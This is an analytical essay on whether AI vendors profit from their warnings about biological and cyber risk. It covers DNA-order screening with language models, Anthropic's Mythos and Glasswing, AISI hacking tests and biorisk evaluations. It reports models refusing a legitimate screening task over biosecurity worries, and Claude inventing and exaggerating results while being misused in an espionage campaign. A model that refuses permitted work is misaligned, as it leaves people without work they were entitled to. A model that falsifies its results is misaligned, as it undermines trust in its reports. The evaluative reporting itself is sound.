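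Hovde and colleagues also argue that regulatory capture is unlikely, but they consider only capture by large DNA sellers and do not discuss AI vendors. Their first reason is that the market is competitive. Four companies (IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control much of the bulk business, while dozens of smaller ones make long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a small share of the cost. This is a good reason to doubt that one company could use the rule to take over the market, but the four leaders could all benefit if the rule kept new bulk producers out. Hovde and colleagues also note that larger companies can spread fixed costs over more orders. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, list capture as a risk because big companies can comply more easily and so stand to benefit. Quartz reported that opponents of a mandate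 make a similar point about the burden on small firms.

Their second reason is that screening is cheap and that free tools exist. That is true of sequence screening, but they acknowledge that human review can cost more, and small sellers cannot get it for free. Language models might help by making customer verification cheap enough for small sellers to afford, which would make the rule less useful to their large competitors.

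The third reason is that officials can adapt the requirements to small companies, for instance by accepting light paperwork from a start-up that already works closely with its customers. That depends on rules the Commerce Department has not yet written. The evidence is also one-sided, since the paper's account of industry support comes from interviews with companies and scientists who had already publicly supported screening laws.

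Under the White House policy, capture could occur among the firms that sell sequence screening. Suppliers must use a NIST-verified screening tool, which will create a list of approved vendors, and a rule that narrow lets a few firms keep the gain. These firms could raise prices if only two or three paid tools pass NIST's tests, but they would have to compete with any free tool that passes. The developer of a general-purpose model would gain only if a screening firm built the model into its tool.

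### A trial of language models as screeners

Acelas and colleagues measured how well language models do the customer checks and how much this costs. They released a preprint in February 2026 and a revised version in July. They built 41 customer profiles from real researchers, found mostly through publications and patents, and paired each profile with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. They included some researchers at institutions on a US sanctions list so that there would be customers the checks should flag.

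Each screener had five tasks: confirm that the customer works at the stated institution, that the institution does life-science research, and that the email address belongs to the institution; check the customer and the institution against sanctions lists; and find earlier work related to the order. The screeners were two of the paper's co-authors, who worked by hand, and five models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and two open-weight Chinese models, GLM 4.6 and MiniMax M2. Each model worked once with web search alone and once with extra tools, such as a direct connection to the sanctions list.

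The best performer, Gemini with the extra tools, passed 89.8% of the tests, against 79.7% for the humans. These scores combine several measures, including whether the screener cited reliable sources and whether those sources supported the screener's claims. On the most important measure, whether the screener raised a flag when it should have, Gemini scored 90.2% and the humans 89.0%, a difference well within chance. Gemini outperformed the humans mainly in documenting its judgements.

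A fully manual check took 15.6 minutes and cost $14.04, counting labour at $54 an hour. With Gemini, a check took 2.5 minutes and cost $1.18, including about $1.08 for a human to read the model's report and decide what to do with the order. Gathering the information cost $0.10 with Gemini and $0.23 on average across the five models with tools.

The models made the fewest errors on European customers, perhaps because English-language sources document them better. For customers in China, they missed a problem with the email address in 15% of cases, compared with under 5% elsewhere. They were also more often unable to decide whether sanctions applied to these customers, because some countries had listed an institution and others had not. For American customers, they got the institution wrong unusually often, with 10% missed flags and 10% false ones, but the sample included only six Americans.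 A seller with customers around the world could not assume that the average result held in every region.

The comparison may overstate how well the models did relative to the humans. The researchers refined the models' instructions repeatedly, while the two humans got an earlier version and no training for the task. Every customer had a public record to find, which students and laboratory technicians often lack. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded everything except the flags and may have favoured Gemini 2.5 Pro. That bias was probably small, since Gemini 2.5 Pro without the extra tools came last among the ten model set-ups. With 41 profiles, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 10 to 14 percentage points in flagging. The profiles were also honest, so the main results do not show how well the models would handle customers who tried to deceive them. Acelas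 and colleagues recommend pilots in which people still decide whether to ship.

None of the five authors lists an AI vendor as an employer, but some have ties to the screening business. Kevin Flyangolts, who signed the June letter, founded and runs Aclid, which sells screening to DNA companies. One of the two human screeners builds screening software full-time. The project's page on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, mentions connections to Twist, Ribbon Bio and several providers of screening tools. These ties give some of the authors a reason to hope that AI-assisted verification works, but not to prefer an expensive model. The study found almost no relationship between a model's cost and its performance.

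The researchers had to exclude OpenAI's GPT-5, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet because they frequently refused the task, citing biosecurity concerns. So in late 2025, the two companies that critics most often accuse of profiting from AI risk by selling safeguards were offering models that would not reliably do this job. Newer models may behave differently, and a company could change the behaviour for approved customers. Still, a company that saw DNA screening as an important market would probably have noticed that its models were refusing the task.

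### What a vendor could earn

Nobody publishes the number of DNA orders, so assume 10 million a year, with 5% flagged. At the average cost of $0.23 a check, DNA sellers would together spend this much on models:

*10,000,000 orders × 5% flagged × $0.23 = $115,000 a year*

If sellers ran the same check on every order, they would spend $2.3 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about 18 minutes, and $115,000 in under a minute.

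Both assumptions are guesses, but they seem reasonable given other figures. Hovde and colleagues put the US market for DNA synthesis at $1.6 billion in 2024, so 10 million orders would mean an average order of $160. If the average were only $16, there would be 100 million orders, and spending on models would be $1.15 million for flagged orders or $23 million for all of them. The 5% flag rate is probably too high. If customer verification costs £73 for a flagged order but only £0.95 averaged over all orders, no more than about 1.3% of orders can be flagged. Better sequence screening would lower that share further by reducing false alarms, leaving fewer customers to investigate.

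The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. Every row uses 10 million orders and gives the whole market to a single vendor.

| Which orders a model checks | Checks a year | Cost per check | Spending a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged orders, at the average cost in the trial | 500,000 | $0.23 | $115,000 |
| Flagged orders, at the cost of the best performer | 500,000 | $0.10 | $50,000 |
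| Flagged orders from sellers that do not screen today | 100,000 | $0.23 | $23,000 |
| Every order, at the average cost | 10,000,000 | $0.23 | $2.3 million |
| Every order, at the full cost of a human check | 10,000,000 | $14.04 | $140 million |

The third row comes closest to what a mandate would add. Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, so a new law would affect about a fifth of orders. Sellers that already screen may also switch from people to models, but doing so saves them money with or without a law.

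The last row is a deliberately unrealistic upper limit. It assumes that sellers investigate every harmless order as thoroughly as a dangerous one and pay the vendor as much as they would pay a person. The resulting $140 million would be about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. All US spending on synthetic DNA in 2024 would be less than 3% of that revenue.

A vendor would receive less than the table shows, because the costs in the trial include fees to a web-search company. Those fees made up 60% of the cost of using MiniMax M2. Vendors would also compete with one another and with the open-weight models, which cost about as much per check as Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4 cost more than six times as much as Gemini and did no better overall, so a DNA seller would have had little reason to choose it. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) noted that the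 researchers also released Cliver, a free tool for the whole procedure. Cliver still needs a model, but the seller can replace an expensive one with a cheap one.

The market could grow. A model might also correspond with customers, read their permits or help experts interpret flagged sequences, which would mean more text and higher bills. Other countries may also mandate screening. The European Union is considering a similar mandate, which Mehta and Hopkins expect it to adopt in 2027. Acelas and colleagues suggest using the same checks for other risky biological products, and for deciding who gets access to AI models with biological abilities. A vendor that owned shares in a screening firm could also gain more from the firm's growth than from selling it a model. But from model sales alone, Anthropic would have to sell nearly three billion checks a year at $0.23 each to earn about $680 million,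 or 1% of its current revenue. Selling language models to DNA companies is therefore a very poor explanation for the vendors' signatures.

### Regulating the DNA seller instead of the model

A more serious suspicion is that AI vendors want the duty to fall on other companies. The letter's signatories ask for obligations on companies that sell DNA and the machines that make it, but not on companies that develop AI models, even though they cite AI progress as the reason for urgency. If Congress saw screening as the answer to AI-assisted bioweapons, AI vendors might avoid duties of their own, such as mandatory testing or limits on the information about biology that their models may provide.

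Avoiding duties under rules for models could be worth far more to vendors than selling checks. If, for illustration, such duties would cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue, avoiding them would save it about $680 million a year, nearly 6,000 times the $115,000 that all vendors together might earn from flagged orders. Even if supporting the letter made those duties only one percentage point less likely, the expected saving would be almost $7 million, three times what all vendors would earn from checking every order. This calculation shows only that the motive could be substantial. No public evidence shows that the vendors signed for this reason, or that the letter has made rules for models any less likely.

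Requiring DNA sellers to screen orders also makes sense because the check works even if the customer used no AI. The idea is much older than the vendors' interest in it. A federal advisory board recommended attention to DNA orders in 2006, DNA companies formed a consortium for voluntary screening in 2009, and members of Congress introduced screening bills in 2023. The vendors endorsed an existing policy, which is weaker evidence of self-interest than if they had invented it. But Mehta and Hopkins count only 3 federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 since 2022, so worry about AI may well have helped advance the policy.

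The organisers may also have left models out of the letter to keep the coalition broad. The signatories describe themselves as having "a wide range of views on how to approach AI policy", and they include Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, which releases open-weight models, as well as people who want much stricter control of AI. Some of them would probably not have signed if the letter had included a paragraph about duties for model developers.

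Some signatories have said elsewhere that DNA screening is not enough. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wrote the day after signing that it should be one of several safeguards, including managed access, which means letting only approved users reach the riskiest tools. Such a rule could apply directly to AI developers. Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown would also restrict Anthropic. These positions count against the suspicion for the people who hold them, but not for every company whose chief executive signed. OpenAI, for example, supports S.3741, a bill whose duties fall mainly on another industry.

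The letter has also drawn some attention to the vendors themselves. On 24 June, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) sent the White House science adviser questions about biological risk. The senator quoted the AI executives' warning, asked about DNA screening, and then asked whether the government should regulate the use of AI in biology. One senator's question is far from a law, but it is the opposite of what a vendor would want if it had signed the letter to keep regulators away from its models. Vendors' later conduct will be better evidence of their motives. The suspicion that they signed to avoid regulation will look much stronger if they relax their models' biological safeguards once DNA sellers have a legal duty to screen, or cite that duty when they oppose rules for models.

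## Cybersecurity warnings from companies that sell cybersecurity models

AI vendors would earn very little from checking DNA orders, but they openly want to sell software protection. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic issued a warning and offered a product together. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, declined to release the model to the public because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software. Outsiders could soon check much of what the company had claimed.

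### The warning and the offer

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long to people with no commitment to using them safely, and thought the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It also concluded that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, a position that suits an American vendor.

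A draft blog post that leaked before the launch was blunter. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted its prediction of models that exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". The draft reveals little about what Anthropic's staff believed in private, since it was written for the public.

The offer was called Project Glasswing. It let eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use the model for defence, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 for every million it wrote.

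On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. A week later it launched Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, according to *Anthropic Prices Claude Mythos 5 At $10 Per Million Tokens*. This routing may explain why Anthropic could release Fable 5 so soon, though it is fair to ask how firm the earlier statement was.

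### Altman's "bomb shelter"

Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" on the Core Memory podcast, according to JBizNews' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Slams Anthropic's 'Fear-Based Marketing' Strategy For Claude Mythos*, which credits TechCrunch. He compared it to building a bomb and then offering the people below a shelter. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes the pitch he imagined Anthropic making: "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". In his analogy, the offer is open only to customers Anthropic picks. Altman also said that some of the safety concerns would be legitimate.

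The price in the joke is misleading, because Anthropic was giving away $100 million of usage. But this was a free trial, and Anthropic had set prices for use afterwards. Altman was right that Anthropic chose the customers. Security professionals can now apply for three levels of access, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a newer model at $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview.

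OpenAI was selling much the same product. Computing reported in *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model adapted for security work, to a limited group of vetted experts. Altman therefore had a commercial reason to belittle a competitor's product, and his company had adopted the selective access he mocked.

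The market is large enough to give a vendor a motive. The free usage averaged at most $2 million for each of the roughly 50 initial participants. If all 200 participants later bought that much every year, Anthropic would take in $400 million, or about 0.6% of its revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The company has larger ambitions, and wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If 100,000 of them spent an average of $10,000 a year, an invented figure, Anthropic would take in $1 billion, or about 1.5% of revenue.

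However, Anthropic kept its best model off general sale for two months. This would have been expensive for a company interested only in sales, unless it lacked the computing capacity to serve more customers or expected the restriction to advertise the model. Its warnings also did not stop the US government from forcing it to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks in June.

### What outside tests found

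The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic had mentioned the two skills together.

The review supports Anthropic on exploitation. Epoch combined about fifteen sets of tests into one scale and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because several of the tests had become too easy to show a difference.

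The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of newly recorded serious flaws across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But companies were also spending far more on the search, thanks to Anthropic's credits and OpenAI's Daybreak initiative, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. AISLE, a start-up, said that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is usually easier than finding it in a large body of code. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in this work was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

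The security writer Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and saying it was untrue that Mythos found flaws better than other models. However, HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to check version 150 of its Firefox browser and patched 271 flaws, more than ten times as many as a comparable scan of version 148 had found with an older Claude model. Unless the two scans cost about the same, this comparison has the weakness that Epoch identified.

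The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that sells no models, ran its own tests of how far a model can get unaided in attacking simulated company networks. One simulation requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say how it would perform against a well-defended network because the simulation had no defenders.

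By December, AISI had results from a harder test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building a network called Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it was able to finish. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. AISI, which has no product to sell, had underestimated how quickly these abilities would grow.

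Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits of the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI security team was watching the network. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but still called the result a significant step up.

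### How fast the abilities spread

Anthropic was right that competitors would catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete AISI's 32-step test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's view that hacking skills increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a vendor can't easily avoid them by choosing not to build a hacking model. That makes the warning more credible, but it also means that every leading vendor will soon have a security product to sell.

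In its June post Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. Six months later, only OpenAI clearly did. Open-weight models matter more for misuse because nobody can withdraw them. In a summary of its work, AISI reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

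### Whether attacks increased

The evidence is much weaker for the most alarming part of the warning, which concerned real damage. VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, tracks which publicly catalogued flaws attackers have used. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the first half of 2026 with the previous six months. The number of catalogued flaws grew by 45%, but the number newly known to have been exploited grew by only 10%, to 495. The exploited share fell to 1.4%, from 1.9% a year earlier according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

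The share of flaws exploited fell because researchers catalogued so many more of them. Attackers still exploited more flaws than before, so the lower share offers defenders little reassurance. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack also dropped, from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025. These figures don't measure the number of victims, and one flaw in popular software can expose thousands of organisations.

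The timing limits what the data can show. The period ended on 30 June, less than three months after the warning, and for most of that time only vetted organisations could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic's warning was about what would happen once such models were widely available. Garrity, who called the claims overhyped, also wrote that the risk was not imaginary and that exploitation often becomes known long after a flaw is published.

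VulnCheck also points out that by November attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is a poor test of the danger, because Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them before attackers learn of them, and a low rate of exploitation is expected if that works. The warning was about attackers who use AI to find flaws of their own. According to HotHardware, Google has confirmed the first case of attackers using an exploit that AI developed, which is at least one sign of this.

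### The dispute over an AI-run attack in 2025

Anthropic had already been accused of using a cyberattack to frighten people. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, reported that a group Anthropic believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. It added that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also made it crucial for defence.

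When US Senator Chris Murphy cited the report as a reason to regulate AI urgently, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on X that Murphy was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture. LeCun said they were scaring everyone with dubious studies so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. He had an interest of his own, because Meta had released some of the best-known open-weight models.

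Anthropic's evidence came from its own records of how the attackers had used Claude. It described the stages of the operation and banned the accounts, but several researchers criticised it for not publishing the technical traces that would let other security teams look for the same intruders. Outsiders therefore had to take much of the account on trust. Some details were unflattering to Claude, which had exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented results, making a fully automated attack harder.

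LeCun's accusation also has a weakness. The attackers used a closed model whose safeguards failed to stop them at first, which makes the episode a weak argument for closed models. It does favor closed vendors in one respect, since Anthropic could detect the misuse and cut the attackers off. Experts have since moved towards treating such attacks as real. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip notes that the International AI Safety Report discussed AI cyber risk largely hypothetically in 2025, but by 2026 included real incidents in which state-level attackers used partly autonomous AI. This is stronger evidence that the threat exists than that Anthropic correctly estimated how much of the work the AI did.

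### What happened to the flaws

Glasswing's purpose was to find and fix flaws. What its partners do inside their own software is mostly invisible from outside, but Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone can inspect, and publishes a running count. On 2 November Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for all its models together:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
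| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The most critical review, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), highlights a much lower figure, the 217 findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counts another 4,866 flaws in the ledger that were reported to maintainers but not marked fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, explains that 217 is lower than 629 because the larger figure is Anthropic's count of all reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered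 the report.

Maintainers were still fixing flaws between early September and early November, when Anthropic's count of patches rose from 421 to 629. VulnCheck concluded that progress had almost stopped, because the ledger gained only 15 fixes over about the same period. VulnCheck's complaint about the record-keeping is fair, though. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Anthropic had not updated the ledger between May and September and that its totals did not agree with one another. Outsiders can check the entries Anthropic has revealed but have to trust the company on the rest.

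About one in eight of the flaws that maintainers know about has a patch. That is low, but more than half of those reports reached maintainers after early September, and patches take time. Fewer than 2% of all 37,966 possible flaws have a patch, but that is an unfair measure of the project because nobody has reviewed most of the possible flaws.

Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real is similarly limited, since it covers only the sixth of findings that outside firms have examined. The 94.2% also includes flaws that others had already reported or that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every finding.

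Claude also rated the flaws as more severe than maintainers did. Garrity found that, among findings both had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. This is in some tension with Epoch's conclusion that Mythos Preview judged severity better than older models. One might worry that a company selling protection would overstate severity, but the high ratings may simply reflect poor instructions to the model, as Garrity suggests.

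Results were especially disappointing for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, found that only one of five supposedly confirmed flaws was genuine, and that it was of low severity. He saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic, 19 described no vulnerability, six described low-severity ones, and nine were awaiting assessment. Few programs have been checked as thoroughly as curl, so it is a hard test and probably not typical.

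Companies with paid engineers seem to have gained more. Anthropic wrote in its May progress report that a release by the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that a partner bank had used the model to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. By then, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic and its partners have reason to present the project well, but the partners were reporting weaknesses in their own products, which reflects poorly on them.

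So the product was good at finding flaws but much worse at getting them fixed, at least in open-source software. Anthropic acknowledges that people cannot check its findings fast enough. It kept its promise to report publicly within 90 days, and says it is moving its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. It also sells Claude Security, a tool for the backlog that scans a customer's code and suggests patches. A vendor that reports many newly discovered flaws increases demand for such a tool, even if every flaw is real. More careful checking would reduce the burden on maintainers. KIberblick's owner, who runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws, checks every finding before reporting it and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of his 120 findings.

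### Encouragement from officials

A government can create demand for these models by telling organisations to use them, and British officials have partly done this. In 2026, AISI and the NCSC published joint advice on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers. In June, *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a case study by the science ministry (DSIT) and the NCSC, described the government's own trials. A government cyber unit is exploring how to apply frontier AI safely to defence across the public sector, and the case study names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as models that brought a large change in ability.

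This is helpful publicity for both vendors, but a trial does not oblige anyone to buy. Much of the official advice requires no AI model. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI recommended regular security updates, strong access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging. After the December test, the NCSC told organisations to take outdated systems offline and to redo any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that German banks were consulting the authorities and security experts about the risks within days of the Mythos announcement.

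## Testing biological-risk warnings against independent evidence

Researchers test warnings about biological weapons indirectly, since they can't ask volunteers to make such weapons the way AISI could let models attack practice networks to test warnings about hacking. They study substitutes, such as a model's knowledge of laboratory methods, the quality of the plans people write with its help, or a beginner's success at harmless experiments. Much of the disagreement is over how well these substitutes measure the actual risk.

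The warnings also cover two dangers. AI might help novices, people with little or no laboratory experience, make an existing weapon, or it might help trained scientists design a new one. A study of one group is poor evidence about the other.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Five kinds of evidence come up repeatedly:

- In a knowledge test, a model answers questions and researchers compare its score with that of human experts. Such tests are cheap to repeat for every new model, but nobody has to put the answers to use.
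- In a planning trial, people write a plan for a dangerous project, some with a model and some with only the internet, and experts grade the plans. The difference between the groups is uplift, though only on paper.
- In a laboratory trial, the two groups do practical work. This comes closest to the real danger, but it is slow and expensive, and the materials have to be harmless.
- In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model. They may find problems that no written test anticipated, but they report a judgement, often without a comparison group.
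- In a report of misuse, a vendor or a government describes what real users did. It can show that people seek such help, but rarely what they would have managed without it.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that uplift studies would be the strongest evidence of biological risk from AI, even though SecureBio is behind the best-known knowledge test. It defends knowledge tests as useful but weaker evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, called for a more precise account of how AI would lead to physical harm, and for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions.

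### Why a high score does not make a novice capable

The June letter compared AI systems with virologists. The best-known test for making that comparison is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

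The virologists' score of 22.1% makes them look less capable than they are because the marking is strict. Each question contains several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone with a 75% chance of judging each statement correctly would get only about 24% of five-statement questions right. A model that scores higher than the virologists does better on this test, but their score does not mean that they usually fail in the laboratory.

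By May 2025 even an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had passed the experts' score, and Anthropic considered the test saturated, or too easy to help decide whether a model was dangerous. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only 107 of the 279 questions, those without images, on which experts averaged 21.1%. It also notes that VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the test measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to carry out an attack.

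A model may score well on a biology test and still not enable a novice to carry out an attack, for several reasons. Experts wrote the questions in technical language. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. An attacker would also need to get a laboratory and materials without attracting attention. Critics also suspect that some biology tests measure only how well a model repeats information anyone could find with a search engine. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* discusses this objection.

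These objections have limits. Ho and Berg observed that virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and that many people already have access to a suitable laboratory. They also thought VCT more informative than other common tests, because it is difficult and tests practical knowledge. A low score on it would be good evidence that a model poses little extra danger, though a high score would not establish that the model is dangerous.

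### The planning trial behind Claude Opus 4's safeguards

Two planning studies published in early 2024 found little uplift. RAND, a research institute, had 12 teams spend 80 hours each on attack plans, and the plans of teams with AI were not significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies used models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

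Anthropic's trial in 2025 produced a much larger effect. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for the first time, a stricter set of safeguards that includes filters to block some requests about weapons. It described the trial in the model's system card, a vendor's report of its tests at release. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

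The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4, but every participant still made critical errors.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8× would keep the risk acceptable and that 5× or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic imposed the safeguards anyway because the result was too close to the limit to rule out the danger. The decision was a precaution and does not prove that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon.

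With groups this small, the uplift figure is also very uncertain. Anthropic gave both averages a margin of 13 percentage points, and combining the extremes gives a range of 1.3× to 6.3×. Ho and Berg also found the thresholds puzzling. The upper one, five times the internet group's 25%, required a score of 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether a plan could score more than 100%. If it could not, even a perfect plan would have counted as an uplift of only 4×, and only the lower threshold, equivalent to a score of 70%, could have been reached.

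Anthropic did not publish the grading scheme or explain where the thresholds came from. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed grading scheme for weapons plans could help someone make a weapon. But the range of possible scores would not help anyone do that, and readers need it to interpret the result.

The rest of the system card was mixed, which counts somewhat against the idea that Anthropic selected alarming results:

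- Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning the models. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, but they also found errors that would have defeated many attackers.
- On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, far short of the 27 that would have caused concern and one fewer than an older Claude model.
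- On two long virology exercises that the model did by itself, it scored 0.83 and 0.72, when anything above 0.80 pointed towards stricter safeguards.
- No Claude model could design DNA that was both usable and able to get past the screening that DNA sellers perform.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. It rated the system "High" for biological and chemical risk, the level for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was adding safeguards as a precaution. Both vendors acted because they could no longer show that a model was safe, which is a weaker claim than saying it was dangerous.

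Ho and Berg reached a similar conclusion after comparing what eight AI companies had published by June 2025. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but also none that ruled it out, so they thought Anthropic was largely justified in using the stricter safeguards. Knowledge tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and most of the public tests had become too easy. Outsiders largely had to trust the companies about the other evaluations.

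### Novices in a real laboratory

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial that the company ran in 2024. Eight people followed basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, and both groups did surprisingly well. It took this as a sign that practical skill may be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested. That is a fair reading, but it is awkward for a company whose remedy is to restrict its models, because if novices can do the work without AI, safeguards on AI will not do much to stop them.

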